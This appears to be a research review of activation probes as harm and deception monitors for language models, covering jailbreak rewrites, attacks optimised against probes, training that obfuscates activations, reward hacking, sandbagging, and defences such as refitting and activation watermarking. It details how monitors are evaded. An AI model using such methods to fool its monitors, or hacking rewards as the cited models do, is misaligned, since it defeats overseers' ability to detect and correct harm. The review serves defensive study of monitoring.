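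The last probe in the table missed only 3.94% of the rewritten attacks, but no provider could use it at that threshold because it flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts and 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automatically searching for better programs, is more promising because it missed far fewer rewritten attacks than the selected probe and raised fewer false alarms on the security questions. However, it missed 11.28% of existing jailbreaks, while the selected probe missed 2.41%. A developer who compared the two only on known jailbreaks would have picked the probe that was much worse on rewritten attacks.

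The experiment can't show whether the probes missed the narratives because the vocabulary had changed, because Gemini represented the requests as less harmful, or because it was no longer going to refuse. Kramár and colleagues checked that the replies were harmful, so the test favours narratives that Gemini answered, and a probe that detects whether Gemini is going to refuse would do badly on those. They first tried a more complicated attack that revised each narrative using feedback on whether it had worked, but it was not significantly better than rewriting the request once.

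## Inputs optimised against the detector itself

An attacker who can calculate a detector's score for any input, or approximate it closely, can search automatically for inputs that lower the score while the model still gives harmful help. When researchers with access to a model's weights have tried this, they have usually beaten its activation detectors, often completely. But few people who attack a commercial chatbot have that access, and probes sometimes do better than text classifiers against attackers who know less.

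### Why a probe's signal can come apart from the model's behaviour

Training a probe finds a pattern in the activations that correlates with harm in the training examples, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that pattern. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this as a main limitation of the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the model's later layers may never use what a probe detects. The pattern can therefore be good evidence of harm on ordinary inputs, but an input optimised to remove it doesn't necessarily make the model's behaviour less harmful.

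An attacker can remove the pattern a probe detects without affecting the reply if the model's later layers don't use it, but removing a pattern they depend on should change what the model does, perhaps by making it misunderstand the request. How well a probe withstands attack therefore depends partly on how much of its signal the model needs to give a helpful reply.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing this by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did so with a probe for truth in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about factual statements, and split its activations into 16,384 simpler components, called features. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's choice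 between "True" and "False" depended on it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Much of what moved the probe therefore had little effect on the model's behaviour, which is what an attacker would want.

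The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues is only suggestive evidence about harm detectors, because the probe detected truth rather than harm and they edited activations directly instead of changing the input. The gap between shared and probe-only features was also smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, editing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and editing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

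A probe can also detect the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) describes a probe meant to detect sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) that had learned to detect fine-tuning instead. It perfectly separated a model fine-tuned to sandbag from the original model, but it also flagged at least 99% of examples from two models fine-tuned in the same way but not to sandbag.

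The loose connection between the harm signal and the model's behaviour may not matter until an attacker exploits it. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds, as Zhao and colleagues did, that harm-related activations can survive a successful jailbreak. An attacker who only wants to stop the model refusing has no particular reason to remove those activations, but one who optimises against the probe does.

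### How far an activation has to move

For a linear probe, it is easy to calculate the smallest change in an activation that would avoid a flag. Take the score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from earlier, with a threshold of zero. Changing the activation by $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. For a change of a given length, the score falls fastest when $\delta$ points directly against $w$, so the distance to the boundary is

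$$\text{margin} = \frac{|s|}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$, the weight norm, is the length of the vector $w$.

Suppose the score is 3, which corresponds to a 95% estimated probability of harm, and the weight norm is 0.5. The activation is then 6 units from the boundary. If the activation has a length of 60, a change one-tenth as long can move it to the boundary. The high score gives no protection by itself, because doubling $w$ and $b$ would raise the score to 6 but leave the activation 6 units from the boundary.

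The same probe can be very stable when nobody is attacking it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random change to the activation typically has about 1/64 of its length along $w$. To lower the score by 3, it would have to be about 384 units long, more than six times the length of the activation. Ordinary variation in wording doesn't move the activation in a random direction, so it may change the score more easily.

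### The input also has to get a harmful answer

An attacker who uses a model through its inputs chooses tokens, not activations. Write $h(x)$ for the activation that an input $x$ produces. The attacker needs an $x$ for which

$$w \cdot h(x) + b \leq 0 \quad \text{and the reply to } x \text{ gives useful harmful help.}$$

Finding text that evades the detector and still gets the model to answer the original question is much harder than moving a vector by 6 units. There may be no text that produces the shortest change, because tokens are discrete and the model's layers determine which activations they can produce. Text that moves the activation far enough will probably also change it in other ways, and those changes may lead the later layers to produce a refusal or an answer to a different question. The margin is therefore the minimum change the attacker needs, and doesn't measure how hard it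 is to find an input that works.

Attackers with enough access have often evaded these detectors. For example, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* describes attacks that cut probes' recall to 0%, although evading monitors made a model worse at writing database code.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found something similar in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which tested seven safeguards on two older open models. On Vicuna-7B, which has little safety training, a linear probe on a middle layer separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful prompts. When an automated attack took the probe into account, the probe blocked none of 300 prompts. The attack lowered the average score by 66.4 points, into the range of harmless prompts, and even the highest-scoring prompt was well below the threshold. The attack got harmful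 answers 73% of the time with the probe in place and 74% with no safeguard.

The probe blocked more attacked prompts on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily, but most of those attacks would have failed without the probe. It blocked 48 of 100, all for requests where the search never found a prompt that evaded the probe. The same kind of attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests.

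Overall, the attack succeeded more often on Llama-2 with the probe (30%) than without it (15%). Extra searching may explain this, since attacks on a protected model continued from the prompts already found against the unprotected one. If so, the 15% understates how often the attack could succeed without the probe, given more time.

### More layers, non-linear probes and several probes

Developers can add probes so that the attacker has to satisfy more conditions. Suppose ten linear probes read the same activation, any one of them can raise a flag, and the activation is 6 units from each boundary. If the ten weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the shortest change that evades all the probes is $6\sqrt{10}$, or about 19 units, instead of 6. That is nearly a third of the activation's length. If the probes have learned nearly the same direction, which may well happen when they share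 training data, the distance is still close to 6.

Ten probes also leave 4,086 independent directions, out of 4,096, in which the activation can move without changing any of the scores an attacker has to keep low. More probes mean more false alarms. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, about 1% of harmless inputs will set off at least one of the ten, so the developer has to raise the thresholds.

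Reading more layers helps in a different way. Each layer builds on the previous one, so an attacker can't adjust the layers independently, and an input that looks harmless at one layer may look harmful at another. But a linear probe on the concatenated activations of every layer still produces a single score, which the attacker can lower by changing whichever activations affect the answer least. Separate probes that can each raise a flag are stricter, but they bring back the problem of false alarms.

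A non-linear probe has a curved boundary, so no single direction works for every input. The distance from a given activation to the boundary is still roughly $|s|/\lVert \nabla s \rVert$, where $s$ is the probe's score and $\nabla s$ is its gradient at that activation. An attacker who can calculate the gradient can recalculate it as the activation moves.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several of these designs against attackers with full access to the model and the detector. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of attacks on Vicuna that got a harmful answer without being flagged.

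| Detector | Recall, Llama 2 | Recall, Vicuna | Harmful and undetected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect: similarity to a refusal direction at selected layers | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP: several linear boundaries at one layer | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF: small neural network on the last layer | 28% | 0% | 90% |
| MTK: the paper's own detector, using every layer | 76% | 85% | 13% |

A fourth existing detector, which reads gradients (how the output depends on the model's weights) instead of activations, had a recall of 12% on Llama 2 and 0% on Vicuna. The four existing methods caught 38% to 83% of attacks that ignored the detectors. The neural network caught the fewest of these, so its relatively high recall under adaptive attack on Llama 2 may be weak evidence about non-linear probes in general.

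MTK did much better, but that doesn't show that reading every layer is enough. It ranks stored prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. Those rankings change in jumps and give an attacker no useful gradient to follow, so Zhang and colleagues used an approximation to attack it. They tried several and reported the most effective, but someone else might find a better one.

Evidence on using several probes is mixed. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added a probe on an early layer, the attack on Vicuna succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the middle-layer probe alone. This wasn't a good test of using several probes, because the early probe mostly detected topics. It was better at distinguishing two collections of harmless prompts than at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

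*BASIS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for prompt injection. It combines a probe that detects injections with one that predicts whether an injection will work. Attacks optimised against the first probe often worked on the unprotected model, but they did not consistently evade the combination. An attacker who optimised against both probes together might do better, and the test used only one model, Qwen3-8B.

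A detector could also read the activations after the model starts replying, when a model that is about to help may represent the harmful answer more clearly. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported testing such a probe against adaptive attacks. In November 2026, Mitra found errors in the evaluation code and announced that the empirical results were not supported, so they are not evidence for or against this kind of probe. The paper had reported that on Llama the probe caught every attack of two kinds and 65% of the attacks that took its score into account, while on Mistral it caught almost none.

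Mitra still stands by a theoretical argument in the same paper. If a defence acts only when an activation at one layer doesn't resemble harmless ones, it will miss any attack whose activations do. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can find such an input and still get a useful answer.

None of these designs guarantees safety. A guarantee would require proof that no text can both get harmful help from the model and score below the detector's threshold. Training and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and an attacker can search the rest.

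### Why some studies find probes more robust than text classifiers

*Activation Monitoring* claimed in 2024 that probes withstand attacks better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. This is hard to reconcile with later results showing recall of 0%. The claim depends on how strong the attack was at each level of access, which the abstract does not specify, so the later results may come from stronger attacks.

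A probe can lose its advantage over text classifiers when attackers optimise against the detector. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on Qwen2.5-7B with two text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, all at a false-positive rate of 1%. Against an automated attack that ignored the detectors, the probe missed 75% of harmful replies and the text classifiers missed 88% to 90%. When the attackers trained their own stand-in for the probe and optimised against that, the probe missed 93%. The text classifiers missed 79% to 85% under the corresponding attack.

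The text classifiers' miss rates fell when the attackers took the classifiers into account. That is odd, because an attacker with more information could always reuse the earlier attack. It suggests that the adaptive search was not very strong, so I would not give much weight to the exact gap between the detectors.

The probe didn't always do better than the text classifiers, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detectors. It missed 33% of harmful replies when the attacks used role-play and encoding templates, compared with 61% and 64% for the two classifiers, but it missed slightly more than either classifier when the attacks used nested fictional scenarios.

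How well a probe holds up may depend especially on what the attacker can access, because the probe is part of the model under attack. An attacker who already has the model's weights needs only the probe's few extra calculations to see how each change in the input affects the score, whereas evading a separate text classifier requires running and fooling a second model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic raise this possibility about their own results in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their probes did about as well as a text classifier 2% of the size of the main model, but the people who wrote the test attacks didn't know about the probes or have access to them.

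A probe can be harder to attack than a text classifier when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Anyone can download a popular text classifier such as Llama Guard and test prompts against an exact copy, but copying a probe on a closed model requires that model's activations. Keeping only the probe's weights secret protects it much less, since attackers in a test by Aremu and colleagues succeeded using a probe they had trained themselves.

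A text classifier that blocks one attack can also fail badly against another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test on Vicuna, a text classifier reduced the success rate of the first attack from 74% to 3%. A second attack, which used a language model to rewrite the requests, succeeded 19% of the time against the classifier and 22% with no safeguard. It used about one-thirtieth as many attempts as the first.

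### Who has this much access

Real attackers come closest to those in these experiments when they target a company that hosts an openly released model. Aremu and colleagues point out that companies commonly offer models such as Qwen and Kimi this way. An attacker can download the same model, train a probe on it, and search for a working prompt offline, where the company can't see the failed attempts or ban the account. Companies sometimes fine-tune or compress the models they host, so some prompts that work on the attacker's copy may fail on the hosted model.

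Someone who runs the model on their own computer has even more access but can remove the detector instead of evading it. For a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, only an insider or someone who has stolen the weights could carry out the strongest attacks directly.

An ordinary customer of a closed model can only develop a prompt on an open model and hope that it transfers, or learn by seeing which requests the service blocks. If the service silently flags conversations for later review, the customer can't see which requests were caught, but has already received the harmful answer. Such a customer may not need to optimise anything, since Kramár and colleagues often got past Google's selected probe by rewriting each prompt once, and feedback helped little. A customer with fine-tuning access can also change the model's weights so that the same request produces different activations.

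## Training that changes what the activations show

How much a change in a model's weights threatens a detector depends on the purpose of the training. An attacker may train a model to evade detectors. A developer may include a detector's score in the training reward to try to make the model behave better. Ordinary training, done without detectors in mind, can also change the activations.

### Models trained to evade detectors

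Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that reinforcement learning can teach models to evade activation detectors, though with less success against detectors that combine signals from the whole reply. McGuinness and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Chameleons*, report that models can learn to evade even activation detectors they were not trained against. Keeping a detector secret may therefore give little protection against an attacker who controls how a model is trained.

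Few attackers with that much control also have to evade a detector, and a customer who can only upload example conversations has much less influence over the activations. The threat is more realistic for a company that hosts models other people have modified, or one with a malicious insider.

### Training against a deception probe

Developers have a good reason to train against a probe: it could discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many replies, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, including any that hack the reward. Developers could penalize replies when a probe detects hacking, but the model might then learn to fool the probe and keep hacking.

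*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in a coding environment where a model can pass the tests by hard-coding the expected answers. Earlier experiments had rewarded models directly for harmful output, whereas here the hacking arises naturally. The paper describes three possible outcomes of training against a deception probe:

- The model stays honest.
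- The model writes deceptive text, but its activations no longer set off the probe (obfuscated activations).
- The model writes a different kind of deceptive text that the probe misses, typically by including a justification for the hack (an obfuscated policy; in reinforcement learning, a policy is a model's way of choosing what to write).

Taufeeque and colleagues found that obfuscated activations came from drift during reinforcement learning, with or without a detector penalty. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Training could produce an honest model if it combined a strong enough penalty with strong enough KL regularisation, which discourages the model from moving away from the probabilities it started with.

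An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a model starts by writing honest code 79% of the time, hard-coding the answers 20% of the time, and hard-coding them with a justification 1% of the time. Honest code earns a reward of 0.7 because it fails some tests, and both hacks earn 1. The probe gives honest code a score of 0.1, the plain hack 0.9 and the justified hack 0.2. Write $R(y)$ for the reward of a reply $y$, $s(y)$ for its probe score, $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty and $\beta$ for the strength of the KL regularisation. If each text keeps the same score throughout, the policy that does best under this objective writes $y$ with probability

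$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y) - \lambda s(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability at the start.

| Probe penalty $\lambda$ | KL strength $\beta$ | Honest | Plain hack | Justified hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 97% | 0% | 3% |

Without a penalty, hacking becomes the model's dominant behaviour. With a penalty but weak regularisation, the model switches to the justified hack, which has the highest reward after the penalty. Stronger regularisation keeps the model from switching because the justified hack was very rare at the start of training.

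The last row depends on the probe giving the justified hack a slightly higher score than honest code. If the two scored the same, about a fifth of replies would still be justified hacks at $\beta = 0.1$, however large the penalty. The penalty can only discourage hacks that the probe scores higher than honest code, so regularisation has to limit the rest.

### What it means to pass a gradient through the probe

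The example can't produce obfuscated activations, because it assumes that a given text always gets the same score. In real training the score $s_\theta(y)$ also depends on the model's weights $\theta$, since the probe reads the model's own activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two ways in which training can lower the score. Leaving out the KL term, the update to the weights follows

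$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - \lambda s_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term makes replies with a high reward and a low probe score more likely, treating the score as a fixed number. The second term changes the weights so that the same reply produces activations that the probe scores lower. A developer who passes no gradient through the probe leaves out the second term. Training then directly encourages the model to write different text, but not to represent the same text differently.

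This explains why Taufeeque and colleagues expect a penalty to encourage only obfuscated policies in the standard form of reinforcement learning, which uses only the first term. But the activations can still drift without the second term, because every update that changes the probability of a reply also changes weights that the activations depend on.

### Measuring the difference a gradient makes

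Fel and colleagues tested this with a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It could learn an honest shortcut for finding the target, or open a file that the instructions told it not to read. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. Every version with a probe penalty nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

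The versions differed in what happened to the probe. In a second experiment, also shown in the table, Fel and colleagues trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to stop giving harmful answers. Balanced accuracy averages a probe's accuracy on the two classes, so chance is 0.5, as with AUROC.

| | Original probe, before training | Original probe, after training with a gradient | Original probe, after training without one | Refitted probe, after training with a gradient |
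|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful replies (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

For harmful replies, Fel and colleagues also started with a training objective that passed no gradient through the probed activations, then added one that did. With the addition, the original probe's AUROC after training was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. The comparison is fairly convincing because it used the same probe in both cases. They ran each harm setting only once, but the gradient lowered the AUROC on both models.

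After 400 updates with a gradient, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful replies below safe ones. Moving the probe to another layer would not have helped much, because probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the training acted on layer 19.

Training with a gradient through a probe can also look successful when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models this way against a harm probe that they never updated. The penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had become obfuscated, here against a harm detector rather than a deception detector. When the researchers updated the probe after every step, the models became much less harmful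 but rarely refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or wrote disrupted text.

In the harm experiment by Fel and colleagues, updating the probe during training did not protect the original probe, which lost about as much accuracy as it did without the updates. Training without a gradient lowered the harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01 at the checkpoints they selected, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 in their runs of the method by Libon and colleagues. But the models also refused more safe prompts, rejecting 14% to 20% of those in XSTest, compared with 2% to 10% under the method by Libon and colleagues.

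The score in those runs came from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's replies. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) take the same precaution in *Features as Rewards*. A frozen copy gives a text the same score however much the trained model changes, so obfuscated activations can't raise the reward. The trained model can still learn to write text that the copy scores wrongly. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned the intended behaviour more easily than evasion of the probe, but say that more optimisation might change this. In long runs by Fel and colleagues, replies turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harm but were useless.

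### Reconciling the two findings on drift

Fel and colleagues describe the original probe as largely reliable when no gradient passes through it, while Taufeeque and colleagues found obfuscated activations even without a penalty. The results conflict less than these descriptions suggest. On the number puzzle, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. It could still separate most cases, but its error rate rose from 2% to between 10% and 13% even though no gradient passed through it.

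The experiments also measured different things. Fel and colleagues took replies that the original model had written, ran them through the trained model, and checked whether the old probe could still classify them. This measures drift in the activations but can't reveal an obfuscated policy, because the trained model didn't write the replies. Their evidence against an obfuscated policy is a direct count showing that the model stopped opening the file. Opening a file is also a distinct action, so a justification may disguise it less well than it disguises hard-coded answers.

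One result casts some doubt on the idea that a penalty changes the activations only if a gradient passes through the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run in which a probe penalty suppressed hacking completely. At first the probe still wrongly flagged about 60% of the replies, but over 400 steps the activations drifted until it flagged almost none. The drift made the probe more accurate on these replies, but it was also in the direction the penalty rewarded, and a probe that flags almost nothing might miss real hacking later. This was a single run, and ordinary drift could have had the same effect. The study recommends measuring drift even when the model's outputs look fine.

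### Probes after ordinary training

A model's activations can change a lot without making a probe much worse at ranking cases. Tsatsos found rotations of up to 35 degrees with little change in AUROC, and simple geometry explains part of this. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages $d$ widths apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

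where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two groups form round clouds and the line between their averages rotates by an angle $\theta$ away from the probe, the separation falls to $d\cos\theta$. With $d = 2$, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89. Tsatsos's probes did better than this rule predicts. On the reasoning models they kept 88% to 98% of the separation, against a prediction of 82% to 86%, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions the probes don't read.

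Fel and colleagues saw something similar on Mistral. In a run without a gradient, the harm direction rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. The amount of rotation is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and a provider has to test the probe directly.

Training disrupts a probe's threshold more easily than its ranking of prompts. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the reasoning models, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

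In the clearest case, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) asked a model with 3 billion parameters whether a statement followed from a set of rules, and rewarded it for saying yes even without a proof. In ten runs the model learned to bluff, saying yes almost regardless of the truth. A probe fitted before this training still ranked true and false cases with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. With its old threshold, however, it classified 55% to 98% of the false cases as true, because their scores had moved across the threshold. In runs that ended with an honest model, the probe was still right 91% to 99.6% of the time with the old threshold.

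If the same thing happened to a harm detector, fine-tuning that made a model more willing to help with crimes could push the scores of most harmful requests below the threshold, but leave them above the scores of harmless ones. The provider could then restore much of the recall by choosing a new threshold. Choosing it requires only harmless prompts, since they are enough to set a false-positive rate.

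*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a harm probe on models compromised by fine-tuning on a few examples. Resetting the probe's threshold with 100 harmless prompts raised balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713. This gain was useful, but the probe still made far too many errors to serve as a safeguard, so the original threshold had caused only some of them.

### Refitting and realigning a probe

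When a new threshold isn't enough, a developer can fit a new probe to the trained model's activations. This usually works well, including when the model was trained with a gradient through a probe. Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to their trained models and got AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harm, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty they got 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. They report the best layer in each case and test on data like the training data, so these figures are probably a little optimistic.

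Refitting a probe doesn't always restore its original score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe that read information from a model's context rather than harm. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half the loss. The unrecovered information may have disappeared from the activations or taken a form that the probe couldn't read.

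*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found much faster drift in models that were still in training. Probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. But the study could repair them without any labelled examples, by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ so that

$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + c.$$

The old probe can then read $A\,h_{\text{new}} + c$ in place of the old activation. This restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. The map should work best when training has changed all activations consistently. If someone trained a model to alter its activations only for harmful requests, a map fitted to ordinary text might miss the change.

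Training could also make information unreadable to any linear probe. Fel and colleagues showed this in a small simulated network. At regular intervals during training, they found and removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature. With 20 or more steps between removals, the network encoded the feature along a new direction, and a new linear probe explained 90% to 93% of its variation. With 10 or fewer steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but a small neural network used as a probe explained 99%.

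The network had stored something close to the product of the unwanted feature and another feature. If the other feature is positive as often as it is negative, the product averages zero whatever the value of the unwanted feature, so a linear probe has no difference in averages to detect. A non-linear probe can still recover the unwanted feature from the relationship between the product and the other feature.

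Fel and colleagues found little sign of this in their language models. Non-linear harm probes had an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than refitted linear probes, and the gain was similar in models trained without a harm penalty. Longer training or larger models might give a different result, so a developer who trains against a probe has some reason to check with non-linear probes too.

### From deception probes to harm detectors

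The effect of a gradient almost certainly carries over from deception probes to harm detectors. The equation doesn't depend on what the probe detects, and Fel and colleagues found the same pattern for harmful replies as for opening a forbidden file. Refitting also seems to work on both, since Libon and colleagues recovered both kinds of probe with the same method.

How closely the probe matches the behaviour matters more. Bottman and Oblomkov note that in the models Taufeeque and colleagues trained, a refitted probe for hacked code still worked, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. A broad harm probe could have the same weakness in a specialised field such as cyberattacks, though nobody has shown this.

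The conditions for honesty are harder to transfer to harm detectors. In the coding environment, hacking earned a reward, so the penalty had to outweigh that reward. Companies don't normally reward harmful answers, and a model that learns to refuse still has a use for the information that a request is harmful. An attacker who can fine-tune the model can reverse both conditions by training it to comply with harmful requests.

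Obfuscated policies also matter much less for a detector that reads only the user's request, because a model can add a justification to its own reply but can't rewrite the request. Training can make this detector fail only by changing the activations the request produces, and resetting the threshold or refitting the probe can often correct that. A detector that reads the reply is exposed to changes in both the activations and the text.

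Even where the evidence carries over, it is of little use for judging performance at the low false-positive rates that providers need, because the harm results above are all AUROC or balanced accuracy. The harm probes that Fel and colleagues studied had an AUROC of only 0.87 before any training, so restoring a probe to that level would still leave a weak safeguard.

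## Detectors hardened against adaptive attackers

A developer who expects adaptive attacks can train a probe to look for different evidence, keep secret what the detector reads, make the model harder to jailbreak, or retrain the detector whenever a new attack appears. Researchers have tested only secrecy and the hardened model against attackers who adapted to them.

### Evidence spread over several segments

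He and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms. Most probes that score every token give the highest scores the most weight, so a single alarming term can trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged a novelist's request for a believable name for an invented disease. Fewer false alarms help against attackers only indirectly, by letting the provider lower the threshold and catch weaker signs of harm.

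The detector reads a conversation between a user and a model. The only part that He and colleagues train is a linear probe with about 262,000 weights, which reads activations from every layer. It scores each token and averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens to give a smoothed score $\bar z_t$. During training, the score for the whole conversation is the average of the $K$ highest smoothed scores, with $K = 8$:

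$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

A harmless conversation therefore has to score low even in its eight highest-scoring windows, and a harmful one has to score high in several.

However, the formula allows the windows to overlap, so the evidence doesn't have to come from separate passages. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens. If one token scores +46 and every token around it scores −2, each of the 16 windows containing that token averages +1, and so do the top eight. The method's benefit probably comes from what the probe learns during training. In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores instead of counting windows.

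The second change penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. Each window gets a weight $p_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, which is larger for more suspicious windows. With $\mu$ for the weighted average score, the penalty is

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

The penalty is zero if all ten windows score the same, but about 13 if nine score −2 and one scores +6. Training adds 1% of this penalty to the usual error. He et al. don't apply the penalty to harmful conversations, because those may contain several separate harmful passages, and smoothing their scores made detection slightly worse.

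On biology conversations, the paper reports a 35.55% gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate over earlier probes that can run while the model is writing. The gain is probably in percentage points, because another gain reported with it, 16.80%, is the difference between two scores, 82.15% and 65.35%. Those scores measure AUROC over low false-positive rates only. Averaging the top windows accounted for 13.5 of the 16.8 points, and the variance penalty for the rest. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, so it doesn't reflect most of the improvement.

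The gain was much smaller on chemistry conversations, where the low-false-positive score rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points, depending on the model. Reading the output of one component inside each layer, instead of the vector that the layer passes on, raised the score more, by 7 to 12 points.

The probe still raises false alarms in long technical conversations, and it mistook questions about a video game in which players spread a disease for questions about spreading a real one. He and his colleagues also say they did not fully test the probe against attackers who know about it. They suggest that such an attacker might dilute the evidence with harmless text or keep the probe's scores from rising sharply.

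### A secret direction for harmful replies

An attacker can often evade a probe without seeing it, because probes trained separately on the same model tend to find similar directions. Aremu and colleagues evaded probes this way in tests, and they propose a defence called activation watermarking. It replaces the direction a probe would find with a random one that only the provider knows.

The provider uses a secret key to generate a random vector $w$, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards $w$ when it writes a harmful reply and away from $w$ when it writes a harmless one. The alignment at token $t$ is the cosine

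$$c_t = \frac{h_t \cdot w}{\lVert h_t \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert},$$

and the training loss for that token is

$$\mathrm{KL}_t - \lambda r_t c_t \;\text{ in a harmful reply,} \qquad \mathrm{KL}_t + \lambda r_t c_t \;\text{ in a harmless one.}$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions, so that its writing stays much the same. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight $r_t$ grows during the reply because harmful replies usually become more explicit as they go on.

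In use, the detector averages $c_t$ over the reply, with more weight on later tokens, and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. The fine-tuning data are replies that already have harm labels, and another classifier marks where the harm begins. Mistakes in the labels or by the classifier can therefore carry over to the watermark.

The attacker in the main test knows the original model and the whole method, but not the key. They can build a watermarked copy with their own key and search offline for prompts that evade detection. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a prompt that evades detection under one key may well fail under another. The attacker can also send unlimited prompts to the real service, but never learns which replies it flagged.

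The table shows the share of harmful replies that each detector missed at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Attack | Ordinary probe | Better of two text classifiers | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and encoding templates | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| Nested fictional scenarios | 86% | 77% | 67% |
| Translation into other languages | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Automated search that ignores the detector | 75% | 88% | 68% |
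| Automated search against a stand-in detector | 93% | 79% | 37% |

In the adaptive test, the watermark caught 63% of harmful replies on average, while the next-best detector caught 21%. This comparison makes the watermark look better than it is, because attackers who practised on the wrong key evaded it 37% of the time, while those who ignored it, as a well-informed attacker would, evaded it 68% of the time. Against the most successful attack on each detector in the table, the watermark missed 68% of harmful replies, which is still a real improvement on the better text classifier (88%) and the ordinary probe (93%).

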